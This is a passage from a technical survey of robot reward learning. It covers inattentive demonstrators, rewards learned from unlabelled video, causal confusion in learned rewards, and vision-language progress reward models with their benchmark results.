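A demonstrator can mislead the robot by not attending to everything at once, even in a task as narrow as carrying a cup across a table. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) describe a person who concentrates on keeping a coffee cup upright and avoiding collisions. The cup passes a laptop at a different distance each time. The person does care about the laptop, but the robot learns to keep the cup upright and then carries it uncomfortably close to the laptop.

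The standard noisy model has one noise level for the whole task. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own level of attention, βᵢ, alongside its weight in the reward, θᵢ. The probability of a path ζ is then proportional to

exp(β₁θ₁f₁(ζ) + β₂θ₂f₂(ζ) + …)

where fᵢ(ζ) is the total of feature i along the path. Weight and attention appear only as a product. A person who gives the laptop a weight of 10 and attention of 0.1 behaves exactly like one who gives it a weight of 1 and attention of 1. With attention of zero, any weight at all fits the data. More demonstrations of the same kind would not help, because they would only measure the product more precisely.

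Merker and colleagues' method, ASQ, first looks for features that the demonstrator may have neglected. It assumes that people keep a feature fairly constant when they are controlling it, so the robot calculates how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. Because some features normally vary more than others, the robot compares this variation with that of simulated demonstrators, some of whom attend to the feature and some of whom ignore it.

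The robot then compares every possible set of neglected features and picks the most probable one. Suppose the variation in laptop distance is six times as likely for a neglected feature as for an attended one. Adding laptop distance to the neglected set then makes that set six times as probable, before considering prior beliefs. If the variation in cup tilt is five times as likely for an attended feature as for a neglected one, adding cup tilt makes the set one-fifth as probable.

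The variance test cannot tell whether demonstrators do not care about a feature or are not paying attention to it, since the feature varies in either case. The test therefore only selects which features to ask about. It would presumably also miss a laptop that sat in a far corner throughout the demonstrations, since the distance to the laptop might vary little even if nobody was thinking about it.

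Next, the robot tells the person it is unsure how to handle the distance to the laptop and asks for more demonstrations that focus on it. If the person now keeps the cup well away from the laptop, the earlier variation was probably due to inattention. If the distance still varies freely, the person probably doesn't care about it.

Finally, the robot learns the reward by maximum entropy IRL, using the same reward weights for both sets of demonstrations but different attention levels. For the original set, it assumes the demonstrator paid little attention to the laptop and a lot to everything else. For the new set, it assumes the reverse.

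Suppose that in a version of the two-route example, a distracted person makes twelve trips, six of them over the laptop. After the robot's question, they make four more and go around the laptop on three. Pooling all sixteen trips gives nine around and seven over, for a reward difference of ln(9/7) = 0.25. If the program instead assumes the person paid no attention to the laptop on the first twelve trips, those trips carry no information about it, and the last four give a difference of ln 3 = 1.10.

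Merker and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated seven-joint arm carrying a cup. The features were the distances to a laptop and a person, the height above the table and how upright the cup was. Simulated demonstrators gave ten demonstrations while ignoring one or two features, then up to five more in response to the robot's requests. The team scored each learned reward by the true reward of the 20 test paths it rated highest.

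ASQ recovered the reward better than asking about randomly chosen features in all four cases with one neglected feature. When demonstrators neglected the height above the table, the learned reward scored well from the start, because paths that were good in other respects happened to stay low. ASQ also did better with two neglected features, though by varying amounts. The simulated demonstrators followed the model that the method assumes, with attention either high or zero, so the simulation could not show what happens when that model is wrong.

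Twelve people then taught a real Franka arm. Each gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks under three conditions. In the first condition, the robot only asked for demonstrations. In the second, it first performed the task according to its current model of it. In the third, it named the feature its model was uncertain about, the distance to a person in one task and to the laptop in the other. An experimenter read the robot's requests aloud.

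The change in the learned reward's score, as a share of the range between the worst and best test paths, was small in every condition:

| Condition | Weighting by assumed attention | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | no | −0.018 |
| Robot shows its current behaviour | no | −0.016 |
| Robot names the feature | yes | +0.021 |
| Robot names the feature | no | −0.017 |

Naming the feature did significantly better than the other two conditions, but only with the weighting. When the team applied the same weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Most of the measured benefit therefore came from how the program interpreted the demonstrations. Merker and colleagues argue that what matters is the justification for this interpretation, since without it the robot would not know what the person was attending to. In the naming condition, participants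 overwhelmingly reported concentrating on the named feature, whereas those who watched the robot's behaviour often misjudged what it had failed to understand.

Naming the feature did not reduce the effort that participants reported. Five participants preferred naming the feature, five preferred watching the robot first, and two preferred no guidance. The request to focus on the distance to the laptop was also ambiguous, because some participants took it to mean keeping a safe working distance, while others moved the cup as far away as they could. So a robot can learn that a feature matters and still misunderstand what the person wants done about it.

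The study did not test whether the robot can distinguish indifference from inattention in real people. The researchers told participants at the start that all four features mattered, and the robot always named the right feature. They suggest that a future version could ask whether a feature matters before requesting more demonstrations.

The method also needs a list of features in advance. In the simulation, the team added distances to an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker, then used the language model GPT-5.2 to remove features that a typical person would not consider necessary for the task. The robot never asks about a feature that this filter removes, so it would overlook an unusual preference, such as keeping coffee away from the fork. Each feature added to the list also doubles the number of feature sets to compare, from 16 with four features to more than a million with twenty. If the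 laptop is not on the list, the robot cannot measure its distance from the laptop or ask about it.

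## Finding the steps of a task in unlabelled video

A robot that learns from video receives pixels rather than a list of features, so a program has to work out which differences between images matter and how far along the task each image is. Sermanet and colleagues tackled this with their videos of door opening and pouring. Their program describes each frame with features from an existing image network, cuts each video into steps, trains a classifier to recognize each step, and adds the classifiers' outputs into one reward.

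### Cutting a video into steps

The team passed every frame through Inception, a network trained on ImageNet, and kept the outputs of its middle and later layers as features. This gave about 1.45 million features per frame, while a video had only 30 to 50 frames.

Maximum entropy IRL would normally have to estimate a normalising constant covering every possible sequence of images. The team avoided this with two assumptions. Any sequence of images is possible, and each feature at each moment varies independently of all other features and moments. The constant then splits into one small constant per feature, which has a known value if the feature follows a bell curve. All the program has to compute is each feature's mean μ and standard deviation σ over the demonstrated frames. The reward for a frame is the log of its probability, which apart from a constant is

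R(s) = −½ × the sum over all features of ((sᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ)²

A feature that is 3 units from its mean lowers the reward by 4.5 if its standard deviation is 1, but by only 0.5 if its standard deviation is 3. The reward therefore depends most on the features that varied least in the videos.

Neither assumption is true, since neighbouring parts of an image change together and each frame looks much like the last. Sermanet and colleagues call the approximation "quite drastic" but accept it because a crude model is less likely to overfit a dozen videos. Another drawback is that the approximation ignores what else could have happened. Ordinary maximum entropy IRL compares the demonstrator's behaviour with the alternatives, so passing through a place that every route crosses isn't evidence of a preference. The simplified version doesn't make this comparison, so it rewards whatever is common in the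 videos, even if the physics made it inevitable.

One mean for a whole video would blend the shut door with the open one, so the program fits a separate bell curve to each step. It finds the steps by choosing cuts that leave the frames within each segment as alike as possible. For example, suppose a single feature takes the values 1, 2, 1, 9, 10, 9 over six frames, and the program is looking for two steps:

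| Cut after frame | Spread before the cut | Spread after the cut | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 3.63 | 2.07 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 3.34 | 0.50 | 1.92 |

The program cuts after frame 3, where the average standard deviation is lowest. It treats each video separately and assumes the steps come in the same order in all of them.

These cuts follow changes in appearance, which may not match the steps a person would name. When the program cut the pouring videos in two, the cut usually fell when the glass was about half full. Somebody who knows the task has to choose the number of segments. Four often gave the most sensible breakdown of pouring, while the door videos split more accurately into two segments than into three.

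### Turning the steps into one reward

Once the program has cut the videos, it knows which frames belong to which step and can train a classifier for each. The team tried two kinds. One was a standard linear classifier that used all the features. The other kept only the 32 features that best separated a step's frames from the rest, which it found by scoring each feature:

z = 5 × |μ⁺ − μ⁻| − (σ⁺ + σ⁻)

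The plus signs mark the mean and spread over frames in the step, and the minus signs mark those over all other frames. A feature that averages 0.9 during the step and −0.9 otherwise, with a spread of 0.4 in both cases, scores 8.2. A feature that varies with the daylight, with a mean of 0 and a spread of 1 in both cases, scores −2. On a pouring test, the accuracy of this kind of classifier fell to zero once it used more than about 8,000 features, so selecting them mattered.

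The paper describes the reward for a step as the log-probability of a bell curve over the chosen features, but prints it without a minus sign:

(1/n) × the sum of (sⱼ − μⱼ⁺)² / σⱼ⁺

As printed, the formula gives a higher reward the less a frame looks like the step, so a program that used it would train a robot to avoid every step of the task. The omission in the formula is presumably a slip in the write-up, because the rewards that the team tested matched the right frames far more often than chance.

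The final reward ignores the first step, which is the starting position, and gives each later step twice the weight of the one before. With three steps, it is

R = 2R₂ + 4R₃

The doubling is meant to encourage the robot to move on to later steps, but it is not potential-based shaping, and it can fail in the same way as Popov's grasping reward. Suppose each classifier gives 1 for its own step and 0 otherwise, and an attempt lasts 50 frames. A robot that holds the handle throughout earns 100. A robot that opens the door earns only 60 if it holds the handle for 10 frames, spends 30 in positions no classifier recognizes, and has the door open for the last 10.

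The team compared the program's steps with steps that people had marked. They measured overlap by dividing the number of frames that both the person and the program assigned to a step by the number that either assigned to it. If a person marks frames 1 to 20 and the program marks 6 to 25, the overlap is 15 out of 25, or 60%.

| | Door, two steps | Door, three steps | Pouring, two steps | Pouring, three steps |
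|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts in the training videos | 76.1% | 66.9% | 91.6% | 58.8% |
| Random cuts, in order | 52.5% | 55.4% | 65.9% | 52.9% |
| Linear classifier on test videos | 75.0% | 53.6% | 69.2% | 49.6% |
| Random guesses on test videos | 33.6% | 25.5% | 31.1% | 25.1% |

The classifiers did about twice as well as random guesses on new videos. When the pouring videos were split into three steps, however, the cuts were hardly better than random ones. The human marks are also somewhat arbitrary, since people can divide a task in several ways.

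Some failures came from limits on what the features could detect. In one test video, the reward stayed flat while someone filled a glass, probably because the clear liquid looked too much like the glass. The classifier for a hand on the door handle was often noisy and sometimes wrong. The reward did recognize attempts where a hand missed the handle and the door stayed shut.

### The test on a real door

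The team then used the door reward to train a real arm with seven joints. For comparison, they trained the same arm with a reward from a motion sensor on the door, and in those runs the sensor also gave the controller feedback as the arm moved. Each training run had 11 iterations of 10 trials. With the video rewards, including those learned only from videos of human hands or other doors, the robot learned to open the door consistently, and about as fast as with the sensor or faster.

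The door experiment is good evidence that a reward learned from a few videos can replace a sensor, but the test was easy for the reward. The camera never moved, the images showed only the door, and the starting motion already succeeded about one time in ten. At that rate, there is about a 65% chance of at least one success in the first ten trials. The reward only had to score that trial above the others, and a classifier that detected an open door might have done this without identifying any intermediate steps. No robot was trained to pour, a task for which a sensor would have been hard to build and the reward was less accurate.

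People chose the videos, the number of steps, the crop and the weights of the steps. Nothing in the videos supports doubling each weight rather than, say, tripling it.

### Training the features on the order of frames

The 2016 method used a pretrained network's features unchanged. Later methods trained the network further so that distances between images would reflect the task. The training signal was the timing of the frames, which every video contains.

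Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues (2017), in *Time-Contrastive Networks*, filmed each action with two phones at once. The network turns each image x into a list of 32 numbers, f(x), called an *embedding*. Training pulls together the embeddings of two images taken at the same moment from different angles, and pushes apart those of images taken at different moments in the same video:

‖f(a) − f(same moment)‖² + margin < ‖f(a) − f(other moment)‖²

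Two frames from nearly the same moment look alike, so the network can separate them only by what has changed, such as the tilt of the cup or the level of the liquid. It must also ignore the camera angle, which differs between images that belong together.

The team matched each frame of one pouring video to the nearest frame of another. With the original ImageNet features, the match was 29.8% of a video segment away from the right position, slightly worse than a frame chosen at random (28.1%). The two-camera network reduced the error to 18.8%. The 2016 rewards could still be useful because they came from classifiers trained on the ImageNet features, but this result shows how much those classifiers had to add.

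The program sets the reward by comparing the robot's camera image at each moment with the frame at the same moment in a single video of a person pouring. The closer their embeddings, the higher the reward. A real arm learned to pour beads consistently after ten iterations of ten trials, but failed when the reward came from networks trained on the same footage without matching the two views. The network needed about an hour of footage, including some 20 minutes of robot arms handling cups, so that it could relate the robot's arm to a human arm.

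If a program matches videos frame by frame and the robot falls two seconds behind the person, the program compares every later image with the wrong frame. Zakka, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *XIRL*, criticize this reliance on timing for tasks that different robots do at different speeds or in a different order. Their method uses *temporal cycle-consistency*, which takes a frame from one video, finds the most similar frame in a second video, and then finds the frame in the first video most similar to that one. Training penalizes the squared distance between the starting frame and the frame this search ends on. The search returns to its starting frame only if the embedding captures something that both videos share, such as how much of the task remains.

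XIRL averages the embeddings of the last frames of all the videos and uses the average as the goal. The reward is the negative squared distance between the current frame's embedding and the goal, divided by a constant. Zakka and colleagues tested this on simulated agents that swept three objects into a zone. An agent with a long stick could sweep all three together and took 48 steps on average, while one with a gripper had to fetch them and took 111. When the reward was learned from videos of three types of agent, the fourth type learned considerably better with it than with the other learned rewards. The team also used videos of people to train a simulated arm, but did not train a physical robot.

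Averaging the embeddings of the last frames gives a sensible goal only if the demonstrations succeed. If the embedding is a single number, 0 for a shut door and 1 for an open one, and a quarter of the videos end with the door shut, the goal is 0.75. A door left partly open, at that value, then gets a higher reward than one fully open. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) addresses demonstrations that may not complete the task.

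XIRL needs videos of the particular task. Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, trained one network on Ego4D, a large collection of everyday activities filmed from the wearer's viewpoint, and used it for robot tasks that it had never been trained on. Their method, VIP, takes a clip and treats its last frame as the goal. It trains the embedding so that the distance d to the goal image follows this rule from each frame to the next:

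d(now) = 1 + γ · d(next)

The distance is a discounted count of the frames left before the goal. With γ = 0.9, it is 1 for a frame one step from the goal, 1.9 for a frame two steps away, and 2.71 for a frame three steps away.

A person sets a task by supplying a picture of the finished result, and the robot earns reward whenever its distance to that picture falls. Ma and colleagues point out that this equals a reward for being near the picture plus potential-based shaping, so what the robot ultimately learns depends on the picture and on how the embedding measures distance.

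On a real robot arm, VIP improved cloning by giving more weight to the recorded movements that brought the scene closer to the goal picture. With about 20 demonstrations of folding a towel, the weighted policy succeeded in nine of ten trials, compared with two of ten for plain cloning on the same features. In a simulated kitchen, a planner using the VIP reward solved about 30% of tasks, and 44% when it could search longer. With rewards from other image networks, longer searches often made the results worse.

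Yang, Tjia and colleagues (2024), in *Rank2Reward*, used the order of frames most directly. Their program takes two frames from a demonstration and trains a network to give the later one a higher score u, with

P(second frame is later) = exp(u₂) / (exp(u₁) + exp(u₂))

The score becomes a number p between 0 and 1 that measures progress. Because the network sees only demonstrations during this training, it can give high scores to places that no demonstrator visited, and it did so in a simple maze. The team therefore added a classifier much like GAIL's, where D is the probability that a frame came from a demonstration:

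R = log p + α[log D − log(1 − D)]

With α = 1, a strange frame that scores 0.95 for progress but has only a 10% chance of coming from a demonstration gets a reward of −2.25. An ordinary frame with a progress score of 0.7 and a 50% chance gets −0.36, so the robot earns more by staying with what the videos show. On a real arm, Rank2Reward learned to sweep every object off a table, while GAIL left 60% of them there. It also learned to open a drawer, which GAIL failed to do. An earlier method, ROT, did noticeably better than Rank2Reward in simulated tests of pushing and door opening.

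### When a later frame is not closer to the goal

Zhang and colleagues observe that methods of this kind often assume that later states are closer to completion. Yang and colleagues explicitly assume that the demonstrations are optimal and make steady progress toward the goal, which is not always true of videos people film of themselves in a kitchen.

Suppose someone rests a hand on the door handle for three seconds. Rank2Reward is still trained to score the later frames higher, although nothing about the door has changed. If the images were identical, the network could only give them equal scores, which would do little harm. But real images differ slightly, because a shadow moves or the person's shoulder sinks, and the network can fit the training data better by using those differences. VIP and XIRL similarly encourage the network to use them, because VIP requires the distance to fall from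 each frame to the next, and XIRL requires each frame to lead back to itself. The 2016 method handles pauses better because it puts frames that look alike into the same segment.

Retries make the reward weaker. Suppose a hand approaches the handle, grips it, slips off, grips it again and opens the door. If the hand looks the same after slipping as it did when approaching, the frames run near, grip, near, grip, open. "Grip" comes later in three of the four pairs that compare it with "near", so the program scores "grip" higher by ln 3 = 1.10. With a second slip, "grip" comes later in six of nine pairs, and the difference falls to ln 2 = 0.69. The order is still right, and more videos without slips would increase the difference.

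More videos don't help when the task requires undoing a step. For example, a robot may have to open a drawer, put a spoon in it and shut it again. The first and last frames both show a shut drawer, and differ only in whether a spoon is on the table. If the reward measures closeness to the last frame, opening the drawer may lower it. The robot could also match the last frame without opening the drawer, by knocking the spoon off the table and out of the camera's view.

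Any reward that scores a single image still has this problem. Zhang and colleagues note that similar-looking frames can mean different things depending on what happened before, and that progress can depend on whether the robot has undone an earlier step. A model that also receives the earlier frames could detect whether the spoon went into the drawer.

### Cues that only accompany success

A network that learns from a shadow during a pause is an example of *causal confusion*, in which a model relies on something that is correlated with the right answer in its training data but does not cause it. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) illustrates this with the video game CoinRun, where the coin is always at the right-hand end, so an agent can learn to run right rather than to look for the coin.

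In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied reward misidentification when rewards are learned from comparisons between behaviours. Irrelevant features, errors in the comparisons and missing information about the state could each make it worse. A policy trained on such a reward tended to move into situations unlike those in the training data, and there it earned a high learned reward but a low true one.

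That study used stated preferences, not video. But Rank2Reward also learns from ranked pairs, using the order of video frames in time instead of a person's judgement, so its reward is presumably open to the same problems. Video contains many irrelevant features, and a single camera can't see what is behind the robot's arm. When a step is retried, some later frames show less progress than earlier ones, so those pairs are ranked wrongly.

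A learned reward can rest on the wrong cue even when the training data are perfect. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained networks on the exact true rewards earned by expert players, which is far cleaner data than any video of a person. In one game, an agent on a small grid earned 1 for moving onto a goal block. The researchers measured how much each pixel affected the network's output and found that it used almost nothing from the image before the move. They guessed that it was checking whether a goal block was visible after the move, since the agent hides the block when it stands on it. To test this, they made up images that would not occur in the game:

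| Made-up situation | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| No goal block anywhere | 0 | close to 1 |
| Two goal blocks, agent on one of them | 1 | close to 0 |
| Many goal blocks, agent on one of them | 1 | negative |

The guess was right, but the mistake did little damage. Michaud and colleagues trained a new agent in a game with two goal blocks, and it performed almost as well with the learned reward as with the true one. Standing on a block earned about 0 and standing elsewhere earned slightly less, so reaching a block was still the best option. They point out that the reward would fail badly if the game had an object that removed all the blocks, because the agent would head for that object instead.

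In the Atari game Seaquest, the network relied mainly on the score display, where a change in the digits was enough to detect a reward. In Breakout, the display changes a moment too late to be useful, and the network followed the ball instead. Removing the display from Seaquest made the learned reward much noisier, but an agent trained on it still scored 540, compared with 712 when the display was present. Agents trained on the true reward also scored less without the display, 934 instead of 1,746. Examining a reward network can therefore show what it depends on, but not whether that dependence will make a robot behave badly.

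Engineers can also test a reward learned from video by changing one thing in the scene and leaving the task the same. Sermanet and colleagues did something close to this with a door-opening reward learned from videos of human hands. The reward still rose to its maximum when a robot arm opened the door, and it worked on doors of other colours, so it cannot have depended entirely on a human hand or the colour of one door. Many other cues went untested because the camera was fixed and the image was cropped.

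### Teaching a robot what to measure

A designer can ask people to teach a robot the right cues instead of hoping that a network picks them. Bobu and colleagues developed this approach in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020). When a person corrects the robot's movement and none of its known features explains the correction, the robot prompts the person for *feature traces*. A trace is a sequence of states along which the missing feature steadily decreases. To teach closeness to a laptop, for example, a person could start the arm above the laptop and move it away to the side.

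Any two states in a trace provide a comparison, because the earlier one has more of the feature. Rank2Reward takes the same kind of evidence from the order of frames. But the person makes the trace to show one quantity falling, so assuming steady change is much safer than it is for a video of somebody doing a chore. The robot learns the feature from these comparisons, adds it to its list, and updates the reward.

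*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends this to demonstrations. The person first teaches each feature separately, then demonstrates the whole task. The paper reports that splitting the work this way reduces the data needed to learn a reward and helps the reward generalize to new situations.

The method gives up the main advantage of unlabelled video, which is that nobody has to explain anything. A person has to spend time on every feature and choose traces that cover the relevant situations, although the robot could help by suggesting starting points where it is unsure. The method also assumes that the person knows what the robot has missed. That is reasonable just after a correction, since someone who has pushed the arm away from a laptop presumably knows why. The assumption is harder to justify when someone teaches all the features in advance, because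 they may not think of the laptop until they see the robot carry coffee over it.

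## Reward models that judge progress from video and language

A *progress reward model* takes a video of a robot and a written instruction, such as "put the spoon in the drawer", and scores how far the robot has got with the task. The designer can set a new task by writing a new instruction, whereas the rewards in the previous section came from videos of a particular task or, in VIP's case, needed at least a picture of the finished result.

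The sentence leaves out most of what the designer intended. It doesn't specify how hard the robot may slam the drawer, or that it shouldn't throw the spoon. A demonstration would at least have shown a gentle way to do the task. A general model has to fill these gaps from its training data, which come mostly from other tasks and reflect other people's decisions about when those tasks were finished. The specification is therefore the sentence plus a large training set that the designer has probably never looked through.

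### Scoring with an existing network

The method that takes the least work uses an existing network, such as CLIP, without further training. These networks turn images and sentences into lists of numbers, so that the list for an image is close to the list for its caption. The reward is the similarity between the lists for the robot's camera image and the instruction. Zhang and colleagues treat this score as a rough prior about meaning, not a calibrated measure of progress, and note that it often needs rescaling or a threshold before a robot can use it.

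An image can presumably match a sentence just by containing the right objects. In *TOPReward*, Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026) suspect a similar problem in one of their early designs, which measured how probable the instruction's words were, given the video. If the video contains an apple, the word "apple" in "peel the apple" becomes probable even if nobody peels it.

Another method, Generative Value Learning (GVL), prompts a vision-language model (VLM) to give each frame of a video a progress value. GVL shuffles the frames first so that the VLM cannot simply give later frames higher values, then puts the values back in order. Chen and colleagues tested GVL on successful robot videos from 33 datasets and measured *value-order correlation*, which is 1 when the values rise steadily through the video and about 0 when they are unrelated to its order. GVL reached 0.57 with Google's Gemini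 2.5 Pro. With two open models, it reached only 0.22 (Qwen3-VL-8B) and −0.02 (Molmo2-8B).

Chen and colleagues suspected that the open models could follow the videos but were bad at producing numbers. Their own method, TOPReward, never asks for one. The program gives the VLM the video so far, followed by a statement that it shows a robot completing the task, and asks whether the statement is true. It then reads off the probability that the next word is "True":

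r = log p("True", given the video so far and the instruction)

If this probability rises from 1% to 50% during a rollout, the reward rises from −4.6 to −0.7. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the correlation rose from 0.22 to 0.87 without any training. With Gemini it fell to 0.43, possibly because Google's interface puts every prompt into a chat format. The team found that chat formatting can also substantially reduce performance with open models, which is a drawback for a reward meant to specify a task.

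To draw progress curves, the team rescales each rollout so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. A failed attempt that goes from −9 to −7 then ends at 1, just like a successful one that goes from −9 to −1, so readers need the raw scores to tell success from failure.

### Finding and manufacturing failures

The other approach is to fine-tune a VLM on robot videos labeled with scores. Most published robot videos show successes, because people recorded them for behavior cloning. A model trained only on successes is unlikely to learn to give low scores.

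*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) scores a whole rollout from 1 to 5. A 1 means the final state shows no change relevant to the goal, a 3 means good progress with major requirements unmet, and a 5 means every requirement is met. The team chose a graded scale after trying alternatives on three simulated tasks. Robots trained markedly more slowly with a learned success-or-failure reward than with a learned progress score, although the simulator's own success signal worked well. The rubric covers only the final state, so a robot that slams a drawer shut gets the same 5 as one that closes it gently.

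The team made examples of failure from successful videos in two ways. The first was to pair a video with a different instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot counts as partial progress on "place pepper in the shelf" and as a complete failure at "clean the pot on the stove". The second was to cut the video short while keeping its original instruction. A VLM checked the resulting scores against the rubric and discarded doubtful ones. The team also added real failures from RoboArena, a collection of policy tests in which people scored each attempt.

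They then retrained the smaller of their two models without some of this material. The table gives the average error in points on the five-point scale:

| Training data | All test videos | RoboArena videos only |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without any manufactured failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that real failures from one type of robot are not enough and that manufactured failures teach the model to generalize. But the same manufacturing process produced most of the failures outside RoboArena, in both the training and test sets. On RoboArena, where the failures were real, training on manufactured examples made almost no difference. Some of the overall gain may therefore come from the model's familiarity with manufactured failures.

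Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, found a use for failed rollouts that nobody has scored. It is hard to say how much progress a robot has made halfway through a botched attempt, but easy to say that the attempt was worse than a successful one. Their model learns three things together: the progress at each frame, whether the task is finished, and which of two videos does the task better. For successful videos, the progress label is simply the share of the video that has gone by. The comparisons come from three sources:

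- a success and a failure at the same task;
- two videos of different tasks, of which only one matches the instruction, with zero progress as the label for the other;
- a normal video and one that runs partly backwards, as if the robot were undoing its work.

The model receives eight frames of each video, so it cannot use length as a clue to quality. The training set has over a million rollouts from 21 types of robot, along with videos of people.

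Human decisions affect this data in small, easily missed ways. Operators often leave the camera running after a task is done, so the team watched ten videos from each source and marked where the task usually ended. In one source, a VLM had supplied the success labels, and many were wrong. The team used another VLM to filter the collection, removing 45% of the rollouts. Reversing a video can also produce events that never happen, such as water rising from a glass into a jug.

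### Progress that does not follow the clock

Labelling successful videos by elapsed time also assumes that later frames are closer to the goal. *ProcVLM* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) instead bases the labels on the steps of the task. A large VLM first divides each video into subtasks. Each subtask gets a weight based on its length, limited to between 0.75 and 1.25, and the weights determine each subtask's share of the total progress. Suppose reaching for a spoon takes 30 frames and putting it away takes 10. Elapsed time would give the two steps 75% and 25% of the progress. Without the limits, their weights would be 1.5 and 0.5. The limits change these to 1.25 and 0.75, so the steps get 62.5% and 37.5% of the progress.

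Within a subtask, the progress label rises with the amount of visual change from frame to frame. It barely rises while a hand rests on a door handle for three seconds. Because the formula adds up the size of each change regardless of direction, the label never falls, and it rises both when the hand slips off the handle and when it grips again.

Feng and colleagues used this method on about 400,000 rollouts. They trained a model, ProcVLM, that writes out the remaining steps before giving a score.

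### A benchmark of 22 models

Lee and colleagues tested 22 VLMs on 2,831 rollouts whose scores a person had verified. Their results, from January 2026, include these:

| Model | Average error, all videos | RoboArena videos only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 | 1.234 |
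| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.902 | 0.936 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |

For comparison, answering 3 every time would give an error of 1.2 if all five scores were equally common. RoboReward has two small versions, with about 8 billion and 4 billion parameters, and the larger one ranked first. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained specifically for robotics, ranked eleventh.

The averages don't show how much error varied between robots and scenes. GPT-5's error ranged from 0.283 on one dataset to 1.366 on another. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest error of any model on one set of videos (0.395), but its error was 1.491 on a set in which robots move objects without grasping them. RoboReward 8B had an error of 1.394 on videos of a two-armed robot. An engineer therefore can't use a model's average to predict its error on a new robot.

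The general-purpose models in this ranking are no longer current. Feng and colleagues tested two newer ones in May 2026, using a different measure and their own test. On videos from the same datasets as ProcVLM's training data, the value-order correlation was 0.52 for GPT-5.4, 0.51 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 0.81 for ProcVLM. These figures can't be converted into errors on the five-point scale, so we can't tell from them whether newer models now outperform RoboReward on its own benchmark.

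Average error also doesn't distinguish many small mistakes from a few large ones. A model that is one point off on two-thirds of rollouts has an average error of 0.67, and so does a model that scores five out of every six rollouts exactly right but gives a 5 to a complete failure on the sixth. The second model would be far more dangerous to train on, because a robot could learn to fail in that way every time.

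### What each test leaves open

Zhang and colleagues distinguish several properties that researchers test under the name of progress:

| What the test checks | What a good result leaves unproved |
|---|---|
| Calibration: scores match a reference, such as a person's rating | That the scores are steady, frequent and cheap enough to train a robot |
| Temporal order: scores rise through a successful video | That failures get low scores, or that the instruction matters |
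| Relative progress: the better of two attempts scores higher | That a given score always means the same amount of progress |
| Attention to the instruction: the same video scores lower with the wrong instruction | That the score tracks how far the right task has got |
| Usefulness: robots trained on the score succeed more often | That the score represents progress faithfully |

The test of temporal order is the easiest to pass for the wrong reason. A program that ignored the images and reported the fraction of the video played so far would get a perfect correlation on every successful video, but it would also rate every failed attempt as complete by the end of its video.

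Robometer's experiments show that value-order correlation can miss large differences between reward models. Liang and colleagues trained three versions and tested them in unfamiliar scenes. The version that learned only progress had a correlation of 0.93. Adding comparisons and then failed rollouts left it almost unchanged, at 0.95 and 0.94. The versions differed much more in how well they ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts. Their scores on Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, were 0.31, 0.54 and 0.64. Ignoring ties, the first version ordered about 66% of pairs correctly and the last about 82%.

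Chen and colleagues tested whether TOPReward's rewards depend on the instruction by giving it 150 successful videos, first with the right instruction and then with instructions from other tasks. The average reward fell from −1.68 to −5.04, which makes "True" about 29 times less likely. They also paired videos of 20 tasks with each of the 20 instructions. After rescaling, the correct pairs received 42% of the total score with TOPReward and 15% with Robometer, compared with 5% by chance.

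Liang and colleagues ran a similar test, in which Robometer did best of the models they compared. The two teams also got different results on temporal order. Chen and colleagues report correlations of 0.94 for TOPReward and 0.86 for Robometer, while Liang and colleagues report 0.40 for TOPReward and 0.94 for Robometer in their unfamiliar scenes. The teams used different videos and correlation formulas, and prompt formatting may also have affected the scores. Each method scores higher in its own developers' tests, so the published figures don't show which is better.

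Zhang and colleagues also want tests of whether a model can detect when it lacks the evidence to judge, for example when the robot's arm hides the spoon. A model that always returns a confident score can be unsafe even if its average error is low.

### Mistakes and recoveries

When a robot in training drops something and has to try again, the usual test of temporal order penalizes a model for correctly lowering its progress estimate. Suppose the true progress at four moments is 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5, because the robot lost its grip after the second. A model that outputs exactly these numbers has a rank correlation with time of 0.8, while a program that outputs only the elapsed time gets 1.

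*Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which the progress score should fall when the robot makes a mistake. Its 3,156 rollouts, about 15.7 hours in total, show one type of robot either turning parcels over and pushing them away or scanning and storing medicine bottles. Labels mark the stages of each task and the frames in which something went wrong, such as an empty grasp or a dropped object. Mistakes occur in 263 rollouts, all of which still end in success.

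During a mistake, the reference score falls as fast as it had been rising, but not below zero. If the score is 0.40 and has been rising by 0.002 per frame, a 50-frame mistake lowers it to 0.30. Afterwards it climbs to the usual value for the end of the stage. The size of the fall depends on how long the mistake lasts, not on how much work it undoes. At the same rate, dropping a bottle lowers the score by only 0.02 if the marked mistake lasts ten frames. Wang and colleagues describe these reference scores as a proxy.

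They also built REMORA, a model that keeps a running memory of what the cameras have shown. It assigns a probability to each possible level of progress instead of producing one number. If an image could come from 20% or 70% of the way through the task, an average would give 45%, which is certainly wrong. REMORA picks whichever likely value is closest to its previous estimate. On the bottle task, this rule reduced the average error from 0.060 to 0.033, on a scale from 0 to 1.

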